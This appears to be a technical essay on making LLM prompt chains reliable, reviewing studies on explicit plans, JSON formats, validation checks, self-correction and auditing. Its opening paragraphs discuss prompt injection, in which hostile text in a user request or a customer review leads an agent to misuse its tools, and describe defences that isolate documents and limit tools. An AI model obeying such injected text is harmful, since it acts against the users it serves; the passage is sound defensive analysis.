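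Several things can weaken the defense. If the user pastes hostile text into the original request, the model reads it before planning. If the system revises its plan after seeing results, outside text can again influence its actions. And if an agent carries out a step, an injection could make it misuse any tool it has. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving each step only the tools it needs. An agent adding up costs would have a calculator but no access to email, even if a later step emails the result.

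Stricter designs also limit what outside text can pass on to later steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest processing each document in a separate model call that can return only yes or no. The shop could similarly have each call choose one category from a fixed list, then use code to add up the totals. A hostile review could then change only its own category, which an attacker could also do by posting an ordinary fake complaint. This would be enough for a table of complaint numbers. If the manager also wants to know what customers wrote, their words have to reach the drafting step, and those words could include an injection.

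## Do explicit plans make the output more reliable?

PlanCompiler's developer wrote its 300 test tasks to fit its registry and compared it only with single prompts. Other researchers have tested similar designs on code analysis, scheduling scripts and long documents. The gains were largest where ordinary code could complete the task from the plan. The evidence that plans help with prose is much weaker, partly because the main study gave both sides of its comparison the same plan.

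### Questions about program code

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. A security reviewer might use it to trace how text typed by a user reaches a database. The tool Joern can trace this, but only through queries written in its own language, which probably makes up very little of language models' training data.

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared three ways of answering a request written in English. In the first, the model wrote a query directly, with documentation and worked examples in its prompt. In the second, it filled in a JSON record, which code then turned into a query. In the third, an agent called analysis tools one at a time, for up to ten steps, and then wrote an answer.

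The JSON record specifies what to look for and leaves the search method to the code. If the request is to trace user input to the database query in a method called processOrder, the record gives the method's parameter as the starting point and a call named "execute" as the end point. The model still has to identify "execute" as the method Java programs usually use to query a database.

Narasimhan ran 20 tasks on two Java projects with four models, three times each. Technical failures made one model's agent runs unusable, leaving 660 of the 720 trials.

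| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Direct query | 43.3% | 55.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | JSON record | 58.3% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct query | 30.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | JSON record | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Direct query | 31.7% | 68.3% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | JSON record | 35.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct query | 30.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
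| Llama 3.1 8B | JSON record | 35.0% | 18.3% | 46.7% |

The JSON record raised accuracy by 15 and 25 percentage points for the large models, but by only 3 and 5 for the small ones. The large models always produced a usable record, while the small ones often broke the schema. When a small model's record was usable, it led to the right result 54% or 66% of the time, about as often as a large model's. Those usable records may have been for easier tasks, though.

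The small models also benefited in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. Llama 3.1 8B returned a wrong result in 70% of trials when it wrote queries itself, but in 18% when it filled in records. This was mostly because bad output now failed a check instead of running, producing an error message that lets a reviewer know to try again.

The 60 trials behind each row cover only 20 tasks, and the repetitions add little information because the models ran at temperature zero and the results mostly agreed. With Qwen 72B, the JSON record was right in nine more trials than direct queries. Eight of those nine involved tracing data, and six of the eight came from two tasks that direct queries never solved. The schema has fields for where data starts and where it ends up, so it supplies part of the solution in such tasks.

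Narasimhan also wrote the schema and the code behind it by hand to cover all 20 tasks. This limits the results to requests that somebody has anticipated, as PlanCompiler's registry does.

The agent was right in 25% of trials with Qwen 72B and 15% with each of the smaller models, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. With Qwen 72B, it used about eight times as many tokens as the JSON method. The scoring put the agent at a disadvantage because its written answer had to match Joern's output, while the other methods' queries ran in Joern and produced output in the same form. Accepting partial overlap raised the agent's score to 35% with Qwen 72B and 20% with Llama 8B but left it at 15% with Qwen 7B, all still below the scores for direct queries.

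### Scripts for data pipelines

*Prompt2DAG* (Alidu, Ciavotta and De Paoli, 2025) tested a method with more steps between the description and the program. The system writes scripts for Apache Airflow, which runs data jobs in a set order. One job loads customer records, looks up each city's coordinates, adds weather data and saves the result.

A model first analyzes the job description in five steps, covering the platform, the components, their order, their settings and any outside services. It records the results as JSON, which code rearranges into a standard plan. The researchers tried three ways of turning the plan into a script and compared them with direct prompting. They tested 13 models on five job descriptions, for 260 attempts in total.

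| Method | How it produces the script | Successes out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | One model call, no plan | 19 (29.2%) |
| Model only | A model writes the script from the plan in several calls | 43 (66.2%) |
| Hybrid | A model writes the script from the plan, with templates as a guide | 51 (78.5%) |
| Template | Code fills in templates from the plan | 60 (92.3%) |

Direct prompting succeeded in 29% of attempts, and the model-only method more than doubled that rate. Using templates as a guide added 12 percentage points (the paper's text gives 21, which doesn't match its own figures), and taking the model out of script-writing added 14 more.

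We can't attribute the first improvement to the plan alone. The model-only method also split the script-writing into several calls and gave the model examples from Airflow's documentation, while direct prompting gave it only the description.

Success here seems to mean only that Airflow could load the script. The researchers also simulated the tasks in each script, and the scripts that loaded averaged about 9.5 out of 10 or better with every method. But they didn't run any jobs on real data to check the results, so a script could load, pass the simulation and still fetch the weather for the wrong dates. The study is good evidence that plans and templates prevent structural errors, but it provides little evidence about semantic ones.

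Alidu and colleagues also argue that the hybrid method uses fewer tokens, at 25,588 per successful script against 58,975 for direct prompting. But the direct-prompting figure includes about 15,000 tokens per attempt for an analysis that direct prompting skips. Without those tokens, direct prompting needs about 7,700 per success, less than a third of what the hybrid method uses. A developer could make several direct attempts with the tokens the hybrid method uses for one success and keep a script that loads, although some combinations of model and job might fail every time.

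### Long documents

A model still has to write the paragraphs of a long document, and it can write badly from a good plan.

For *LongEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 166 research papers, Wikipedia articles and blog posts written by people. A model summarized each section in a few sentences, and these summaries became the plan. Other models then tried to recreate the documents. A model wrote the whole document in one call in the direct version, and one section per call in the plan-based version, where each call also included the sections written so far.

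The comparison measures the effect of writing section by section, not the effect of planning, because both versions received the plan. The plans also came from finished documents, so they were probably better than any a model would have written in advance.

The researchers compared the two versions on research papers only. A model scored how well each text followed the plan and how much it repeated itself, and code compared its length with the requested length. Higher scores are better, so a high repetition score means little repetition.

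| Model | Length: one call | Length: by section | Repetition: one call | Repetition: by section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 | 93 | 82 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13 | 94 | 81 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 93 | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58 | 98 | 40 | 72 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 17 | 75 | 67 | 72 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 28 | 89 | 69 | 70 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 55 | 97 | 50 | 60 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 17 | 75 | 73 | 60 |
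| InternLM2.5-20B | 18 | 75 | 75 | 62 |

Writing by section raised GPT-4o's overall score from 61 to 82, and the other models' scores rose too. But the overall score is the average of the scores for length, repetition and following the plan, and most of the gain came from length. GPT-4o's score for following the plan rose only from 82 to 87. Without the length score, the version it wrote directly would have scored higher than the one it wrote by section.

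The direct texts scored better on repetition for five of the nine models, although Wu and colleagues describe these texts as highly repetitive. This may be because short texts have less room for repetition. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3.3-70B produced the longest and most repetitive direct texts. Writing by section made their texts longer and less repetitive, which is the study's best evidence for the method.

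It isn't clear how well the judge measured repetition. The researchers tested the judge by replacing sections with sections from other texts, and the repetition score hardly changed, as they expected. They didn't test whether adding repeated passages lowers the score.

*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compared writing with and without an outline. Four of the seven methods made an outline first: SuperWriter, StoryWriter, CogWriter and Dome. The others were a plain prompt, a prompt to think step by step, and a method that revised its own draft. Song tested the methods on single chapters, several chapters and whole books.

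No method scored highest on every measure. On one scale of writing quality, SuperWriter averaged 6.50 out of 10, the plain prompt 6.07, and the other three outline methods less. On a second scale, the plain prompt averaged 6.70 and SuperWriter 6.61. SuperWriter scored highest for single chapters on the first scale, but the plain prompt scored higher than SuperWriter for whole books on both scales. These gaps are smaller than the usual spread of scores for a single method.

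Better outlines were only moderately associated with better writing. Correlations between related outline and writing scores, such as an outline's consistency and the text's coherence, ranged from 0.45 to 0.58, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. Song concludes that researchers should evaluate outlines and finished texts separately.

This is weak evidence for or against outlines. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, both wrote and judged the texts, and it may have favored its own style. Each method's average covers only nine texts, based on six source documents. Song also had the methods outline and rewrite existing texts instead of developing new ideas, and ran some of them without important parts, such as SuperWriter's revision stage. The outline scores also conflict, with CogWriter second-best overall in the main results and worst in the appendix.

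These two studies give the kitchen shop's manager little reason to expect better paragraphs from a plan.

### Does a strict format get in the way of reasoning?

A model that writes a plan as JSON has to work out the plan and get the format right at the same time. Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML. Many researchers blamed schema enforcement, because blocking tokens that don't fit the schema can push a model away from what it would otherwise write.

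Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested that explanation by requesting a format with and without enforcing it. On questions in math, science and logic, the request alone lowered the scores of six open-weight models by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer closed models scored almost as well when asked for a format as when not. Two of them did better on logic puzzles, apparently because filling in the fields made them work through the problem in order.

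Reasoning first and formatting afterwards, in effect a two-step prompt chain, recovered most of the loss. When the first call produced a free-form answer and the second converted it to the required format, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found larger losses on hard problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that had resisted the effect in the earlier study, fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on competition math when it had to answer in JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition, a difference of seven problems out of 133. On school math, no model's accuracy changed significantly.

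Haiku lost points largely because its JSON answers often reached the length limit before they were complete. GPT-4o-mini's 28-point loss had another cause, because it did just as badly with a limit four times as high. The schema probably mattered too. Lee and colleagues used simple schemas with fields for the reasoning and the answer, while Fan's also required the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Haiku lost only eight points when asked for the same details in ordinary prose.

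Other recent results don't settle the question. Fan cites a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) found that enforcing a format can lower accuracy much more than requesting it. Asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.2 for Qwen3-8B. An earlier, much worse result for Qwen came from cutting off its thinking too soon. *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) distinguishes constraints that fix only the form of an answer from constraints that build in a helpful pattern of reasoning.

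In most of these experiments, a model had to solve a problem inside the format, whereas a plan can leave the calculations to code. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls, where the structure is part of the correct answer. In Narasimhan's comparison, the JSON record improved the results of all four models, though it may have impaired their reasoning.

The small models in that comparison still broke the schema often, and Narasimhan suggests that enforcement might help. But Llama 3.1 8B, which failed to produce a usable record in 47% of trials, also lost 25 points under enforcement in the November test. *The Constraint Tax* suggests this may happen because small models need to write down partial results as they work, and a rigid schema leaves no good place to do so. It is safer to let the model reason in free text before it writes the plan.

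### When the plan is wrong

If the plan for the shop's report leaves out a complaint, the steps that follow will leave it out too. The Prompt2DAG experiment gives some idea of how much such omissions matter. Alidu and colleagues had another model compare each JSON analysis with the original job description. With the hybrid method, failed runs averaged 2.7 missing items and successful runs averaged 1.2.

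Some jobs may be harder both to analyze and to program. Direct prompting is a useful check because it doesn't use the analysis. Its failed runs had 1.6 missing items and its successful ones 1.4, a much smaller gap than in the hybrid method. Bad plans therefore probably caused some of the hybrid method's failures.

The successful runs are just as worrying because their plans were missing more than one item on average, and Airflow can load a script that leaves something out. In a real deployment, the developer might not notice the omission until the data came out wrong.

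Ordinary prompt chains also have this problem, as when the shop's extraction step dropped the replacement kettle. A plan at least puts the decisions in one place, where somebody can review them before the run. The developer can also give later model calls the original request along with the plan, so that they may detect what is missing. Template code can't make this check and would follow a bad plan exactly.

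### When the plan can't change

A plan written in advance also depends on guesses about what will happen during the run. Suppose the shop's plan has one section for each product, but the March reviews are mostly about a website failure. A fixed plan would scatter those reviews across the product sections, while an agent could reorganize the report.

The freedom to adapt didn't help the agent in Narasimhan's comparison, where it never solved a task that the same model couldn't solve with the JSON record. But a single query could answer each request, so the agent had little to adapt to. Narasimhan argues for constraining the model only in such formal domains and accepts that planning and improvising can be valuable in exploratory work.

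In *FlowMind* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the plan after the work instead. It first completes a task using whatever tools it needs. It then loses access to those tools and writes a structured workflow based on the record of what it did. Because the workflow is for later use, the researchers tested it on new inputs. The shop could let a model work through the March reviews freely and then have it write a workflow for April.

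The researchers tested five models on 141 artificial tasks in math, logic, data processing and text editing. Each model worked both step by step and from a plan made first. With each method, it built the workflow either during the task or afterwards. The table shows the share of tasks for which the workflow passed.

| Model | Step by step, workflow during task | Plan first, workflow during task | Step by step, workflow afterwards | Plan first, workflow afterwards |
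|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 17.7% | 18.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.9% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.3% | 19.1% | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3% | 24.1% | 26.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 32.6% | 23.4% | 35.5% |

Writing the workflow after the task usually helped, but GPT-5 did worse this way when it worked step by step. For four of the five models, the best method still began with a plan. The results therefore support separating the task from the write-up, but not working without a plan.

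One reason for separating the task from building the workflow is that in 133 of 200 failures analysed, models working step by step had largely done the task correctly but never built a workflow. Committing to a workflow early caused many runs to go unfinished. GPT-5 completed only 43% of its runs when it planned first and built the workflow during the task, compared with all of them when it built the workflow afterwards. However, building it afterwards raised GPT-5's pass rate by only three percentage points, or about four tasks.

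Even with the best method, almost two thirds of the workflows failed. From a single run, the model sees what worked for one set of inputs, but other inputs may require a step that the run never needed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a summary can also omit rare decision points from the run. Writing the workflow afterwards did not correct mistakes in the original work either. With Qwen3-8B, 26% to 34% of workflows passed after a successful run, but at most 1.6% passed after a failed one.

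## Where should checks go, and what do they catch?

A model can still make mistakes when carrying out a good plan. The kitchen shop's extraction step might record a $40 refund as $400, and the drafting step might describe four complaints as "dozens." A validation step at a handoff could catch some of these errors before they reach later steps. Which ones it catches depends on what it compares the output with, and the benefit also depends on what the system does next.

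### Form, source and judgment

A check of form tests only whether the output has the right shape. PlanCompiler's seven checks are mostly of this kind, as is any schema check. A check against a source compares the output with something outside it. For example, code could confirm that every quotation in the shop's report appears word for word in the review it cites. Another model is needed to judge looser questions, such as whether "customers are furious about leaks" is a fair summary of nine reviews. The developer can give that model the reviews or ask it to judge the sentence without them.

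*PIPE-Cypher* (2026) illustrates how much a check of form can miss. The researchers ran a series of checks on database queries that a model wrote for a benchmark. For one database, 99.8% of the unconstrained model's queries had valid syntax, but only 59.9% matched the structure of the database, 47.8% ran, and 14.4% passed a final judgment of their content.

### What happens after a failure

When an output fails a check, the system can stop the run, ask the model to try again, correct the value, or withhold the doubtful item and continue with the rest. Code can make a correction only when the right value is available. If the report gives 14 leaks and the plan lists nine, code can replace 14 with nine. But if a complaint cites a review that doesn't exist, code can reject the complaint but can't supply the right citation.

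*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) added two kinds of rule to DSPy, a framework for building chains. When an output breaks a rule, the software sends the output and an error message back to the model and asks it to try again. If the retries run out, an "Assert" rule halts the chain, while a "Suggest" rule logs a warning and lets the chain continue.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, retries raised the share of quiz questions in valid JSON from 37.6% to 98.8%. They improved correctness much less in a chain that searched for information and answered questions. The chain's rules limited the length of search queries and discouraged repeated ones. Retries raised the pass rate for these rules from 66.2% to 88.0%, but raised correct answers only from 41.6% to 43.0%, or seven questions out of 500. In a tweet-writing task, the share of tweets that obeyed a ban on hashtags rose from 19.8% to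 67.6%, while the share containing the right answer fell from 46.0% to 41.0%. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the rules sometimes conflicted, so that fixing one problem brought back another.

Someone also has to decide which rules to write. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws ideas from the edits developers make to their prompts. If a developer adds "don't mention the user's race" to a prompt for movie recommendations, the model probably did mention it at some point and may do so again. SPADE turns such edits into candidate checks, often more than 50 from a few edits. It then uses a small set of labeled outputs to choose checks that catch most bad outputs without rejecting many good ones.

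On nine applications, with about 75 examples each, SPADE selected 14% fewer checks than simpler methods and had a 21% lower rate of false alarms. False alarms matter because an output has to pass every check. If ten checks each independently reject 3% of good outputs, together they reject 26%.

### How a false figure turns into prose

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested where in a chain to put checks. Their chain answered questions about companies' financial filings in four steps. A "researcher" extracted figures, an "analyst" calculated changes and ratios, a "writer" produced a report of 300 to 500 words, and a "reviewer" checked it for consistency. Each later step received only the text from the step before it.

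The experiment used 140 questions. After the researcher step, software planted 346 false figures, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In Singh and Pawar's example, the researcher's output gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase over the previous year. The writer then reports rising costs and blames supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report because it is consistent.

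An 8.3% increase to $71.2 billion implies that the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would have shown a 4% decrease. The report therefore explains an increase that never happened. This example is probably an illustration rather than one of the 346 cases, because the figure is off by only 12.8%, less than the experiment's minimum.

Singh and Pawar first measured how many of the planted figures they could detect after each step. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, while ordinary code compared the numbers with reference values.

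| Output checked | GPT-4o | Comparison with reference values | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came before the reviewer, which changed little. In the final reports, neither method detected 82 of the 346 false figures. But all the percentages are out of 346, even though a chain can drop a false figure. In a later run with a different model, almost 40% of the false figures were gone from the final reports without any check. Singh and Pawar don't separate figures that a detector overlooked from figures the chain had dropped, so the table probably overstates how much harder the false figures became to detect.

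When four other models checked the researcher's output, the stronger ones caught more of the false figures, but none caught them all. The rates ranged from 51.4% (Llama-3-70B) to 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B). The judges were better at spotting false percentages than false dollar amounts, since a wrong amount can look plausible to someone without the filing. Singh and Pawar don't report how often the judges objected to correct figures, which matters because a judge that objected to every figure would have scored 100%.

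### Checking at the end or at every handoff

Singh and Pawar then ran three versions of the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. The second had a check after the last step, which could detect false figures but not change the report. The third had the same kind of check after each of the first three steps, but it also flagged false figures and included an instruction for the next step to use corrected ones.

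| | No check | End check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of the false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Rated quality, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their experiment can't establish this because the end check, besides coming later, couldn't correct anything, so it was bound to do about as well as no check. The results show that correcting false figures works better than only detecting them. A test of timing would need an end check that could replace figures or send the report back.

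Such a check could have found many errors. In the first experiment, the comparison with reference values still flagged 67.1% of the false figures after the last step. The writer's sentence also still contains Boeing's false $71.2 billion, which code could compare with the filing. But correcting the amount at that point would leave the 8.3% and the supply chain explanation in place. This is a good reason to expect early correction to work better, though the experiment didn't test it.

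The checks also benefited from having reference values for the figures in advance, which most working chains lack. In the first experiment, these included the researcher step's output from before the software altered it. A developer would need another source of reliable values, and if code could extract them all from the filings, the chain would hardly need a model for its first step.

Planting every error right after the first step also favored the first check. If the writer step had misread a correct figure, only the third check could have caught it before the reviewer step.

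### Gaps in the corrected reports

The checks at each handoff rejected 266 figures, only one of which was correct. But later steps didn't always follow the correction. In 87 cases, the chain removed the false figure and left a gap in the report instead of adding the correct one. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next step's prompt. Code could go further and replace the number before the next step runs.

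These gaps help explain why the quality rating was lower, at 3.93. The rating measured internal consistency and was made without access to the correct figures, so a coherent report based on a false number could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

The size of the quality loss is uncertain. The versions with no checks and with an end check produced their reports in the same way, so the 0.28-point difference between their ratings must be due to chance. The version with checks at each handoff scored 0.51 points below one of them but only 0.23 below the other.

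### Does the chain need all three checks?

The first check caught 75.4% of the false figures, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Together they caught 76.9%, so the last two found only five figures that the first had missed.

Singh and Pawar treat the share that each check missed as the chance of escaping it, and multiply:

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

They attribute the difference between this predicted survival of 10.6% and the measured 16.2% to problems such as rounding and changes of format. But as in the $a^n$ model, multiplying the rates works only if each one applies to the figures that escaped the earlier checks. These rates are shares of all 346 figures, and the checks mostly caught the same ones. The share that escaped all three was 23.1%, and survival was lower because at least 24 of the 80 uncaught figures dropped out of the reports anyway.

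The third check had far fewer false figures to find, because only 24.6% of them were still in the text when it ran. So its low rate also doesn't show that 89.3% of errors become undetectable once they are in prose.

Singh and Pawar recommend investing in the first check before the others, but catching a false figure didn't always remove it. After the first check, 70.2% of the false figures still appeared in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% in the version without checks. After the second check, 24.6% appeared in the writer's output, compared with 65.9% without checks. The second check may have helped by repeating corrections that the analyst step had ignored. Singh and Pawar didn't run a version with only the first check, which would have shown whether the shop could skip the others.

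Checks at several handoffs also help a developer find the source of an error. *Verifying AI-Written Code with Independent Checks* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a date that lost its time of day somewhere between the original data and the published page. Finding where this happened took most of the effort, because nothing had recorded where the value changed.

### Withholding a record doesn't fix it

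Singh and Pawar used checks to try to correct errors, but many systems instead withhold output that looks doubtful. Suppose the shop's extraction step produces 1,000 records, of which 900 are right, and a check withholds 100 of them, 70 wrong and 30 right. Accuracy among the remaining 900 rises from 90% to 96.7%, but the yield, the share of records the system delivers, falls from 100% to 90%, and the shop has 870 correct records instead of 900. The manager could recover the other 30 by having someone review everything the check withheld.

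This distinction is central to InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, which reports on a late-2026 benchmark of six safeguards added on top of a model. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks did better than paid models. The first extraction step limited the chain's total yield, so InfoQ recommends fixing extraction before adding more checks, and focusing more on yield than on raw accuracy.

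A model can also lower the yield by itself if it often fails to return a usable answer. In Fronset's *Answer Coverage and Conditional Quality* (2026), a vendor's benchmark, Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 9.67 out of 10 for extracting structured facts but answered only 40% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.54 but answered twice as often. The shop would probably get more usable records from DeepSeek unless it retried or used a second model.

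Voting has done better elsewhere than in InfoQ's benchmark. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it typically added 10 to 20 percentage points to the accuracy of step-by-step reasoning in studies that included GPT-3. Hazy Research's *Weaver* (2025) reports a much smaller gain on very difficult science questions, from 42.9% accuracy when taking the first answer to 45.5% with majority voting. The vote often failed to select a correct answer that the model had produced, and always picking a correct answer when there was one would have given 82.8%.

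*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' expected accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested, because the models' most likely answer was often wrong. Neither the winning answer's share of the vote nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens reliably identified these cases. A system that withholds only answers with a split vote would therefore release some wrong answers that won by a wide margin.

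InfoQ also recommends replacing generation with lookups wherever possible, which prevents some errors. Microsoft (2026) describes a system that does this with log entries. A model decides which section each entry belongs in and fills in a few fields, with every answer tied to the entry's identifier. Code then builds the record from the original log and adds only those answers, so the model cannot miscopy the rest. The shop could handle quotations the same way, with the model choosing a review number and code inserting the customer's words.

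### Models that recheck their own answers

Self-correction can change a right answer as well as a wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) measured both effects in 29 open-weight models. Each model answered a question, then received its answer back with an instruction to reconsider but no new evidence. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 setups on yes-or-no questions about a text, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on reasoning about cause and effect.

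As in the earlier repair model, the net effect of rechecking depends on how many answers are initially wrong. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers to the yes-or-no questions and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, rechecking helps only if initial accuracy is below about 86.5%. The model started at 89.3%, so rechecking lowered its accuracy by about one point, correcting 122 answers but making 159 wrong.

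The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers in mathematics, while changing 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. But its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, because it started with many more errors to correct.

The wording of the request matters too. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models on the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least. Pushing the models harder to change their answers made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

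Zhang also trained a separate predictor to decide, from the first answer, whether to ask for a revision. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% at first, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% with the predictor. But on the cause-and-effect questions, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 56.1% at first, 83.7% when it revised every answer and 56.1% with the predictor. Zhang considers these results exploratory, partly because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that the predictors were always tested on separate data. A developer would need to compare no revision, revising every answer and using a predictor on the shop's own reviews.

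## Can an auditor trust the plan as a record of what happened?

An auditor has to work out how a finished chain produced its output, using that output and whatever files the system saved. At the kitchen shop, this might be an accountant who asks in June why the March report put leaking kettle lids at the top of the list. The shop's explicit plan lists each section and the complaints that section covers, but the model wrote the plan before the drafting steps ran, so it describes only what the system was supposed to do.

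### What an audit needs

A chain is auditable if an outsider can use its records to determine how the chain produced a particular output. The records must be complete, the system must have carried out the plan, the output must have depended on the plan, and the outsider must be able to find any faulty step.

Any of these can be missing. If the shop kept the plan but deleted the reviews, the accountant couldn't check whether complaint c1 was really about a kettle. The drafting step might have skipped c2, the dripping coffee machine, even though the plan put it under "Leaks." If the drafting step also received the original reviews, it might have written the whole section from them, so the section would agree with the plan, but changing the plan wouldn't have changed the text. Even with a complete record and a chain that followed its plan, the accountant could miss one bad line among hundreds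 of complaints.

A clear plan can't rule out the last three of these problems. Rerunning the chain in June wouldn't help much either, because the new run might produce a different plan, just as Sarkar's models often extracted different structures from the same prompt.

### Does the answer follow an edited plan?

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited models' intermediate work and checked whether the final answers changed to match. They tested 12 open models on four benchmarks. In each benchmark, the model first writes a structure, such as a grading rubric, and then gives an answer based on it. Ordinary code could compute that answer from the structure, so each edit has exactly one correct final answer.

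The researchers corrected the model's original structure if it was wrong and introduced an error if it was right. They left the original task in the prompt and inserted the edited structure as the beginning of the model's own reply, ending with words such as "Final grade." The model then completed the reply.

They used two measures. Let $m_i$ be the model's structure in case *i*, $y_i$ its answer, and $C(m_i)$ the answer that code computes from the structure. The first measure is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches its own unedited structure:

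$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i)=y_i\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The stricter measure also requires the new answer, $y_i^*$, to match the edited structure, $m_i^*$:

$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i)=y_i \text{ and } C(m_i^*)=y_i^*\big]$$

For example, Qwen3-8B graded a student's explanation of why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. It marked seven of eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model gave a 6. This case counts toward both measures, but it would have counted only toward $F_{\text{ID}}$ if the model had still given a 7.

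The paper's other grading example doesn't quite fit the paper's description of it. The model marked four rubric items true but gave a 6, which the paper treats as a match. When the researchers corrected the rubric so that two items were true, the model gave a 2. The new grade followed the correction, but the example should fail both measures because the original grade didn't match the rubric.

| Benchmark | What the model writes first | Answer matches before the edit | Answer matches before and after | Gap in points |
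|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | True-or-false rubric | 63% | 46% | 18 |
| AVeriTeC (checking claims) | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| TabFact (checking statements against a table) | Query over the table | 29% | 22% | 7 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what a function returns) | Trace of the function's variables | 46% | 23% | 24 |

*Averages over all 12 models, with gaps calculated before rounding.*

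Somov and colleagues report average gaps of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks. Their averages appear to leave out the largest model, Qwen3-235B, and including it raises the top of the range to 24. The gap on TabFact is small partly because the models' answers rarely matched their queries even before the edit. About a quarter of the TabFact answers that matched at first stopped matching after the edit, compared with about half on CRUXEval.

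The models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is discouraging for a manager who wants to repair a bad plan. But the two groups of cases may not be comparable, because the researchers could correct only structures the model had got wrong, and those probably came from harder problems.

### Why some answers ignored the edits

A model might ignore an edit because it can't work out what the new structure implies, or because it bypasses the structure and solves the original task directly.

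To remove the first difficulty, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that computed the answer, so each model only had to pass the edited structure to the tool. The gap fell below three points in most combinations of model and benchmark, though two of the smallest models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points on grading. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the starting gaps in this test don't match the main results. For example, Qwen3-8B's starting gap on checking claims is 63 points in this test but 41 in the main table.

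The paper concludes that the gap is largely computational. This is plausible for grading, where the strongest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points. It is less convincing for code, where Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own traces 74% of the time before the traces were edited, but matched both the original and the edited traces only 16% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a function adds one to a number and doubles the result, so given 3 it returns 8. If someone changes the middle value in the trace from 4 to 7, the answer that matches the trace is 14. A model that still answers 8 has given the function's correct output but has not followed the edited trace.

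Somov and colleagues also think the stronger models bypassed the traces in this way. The tool prevents this by requiring the model to submit the trace to get an answer. Because the tool removes both obstacles at once, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Delegating the answer to the tool made it depend on the structure, but average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval and from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC, and barely changed on grading. The models had probably been getting some answers right despite mistakes in their queries and traces, and some of their tool calls may have been faulty. Having code compute the answer from the plan, as PlanCompiler does, makes the output easier to explain but also exposes it to every mistake in the plan.

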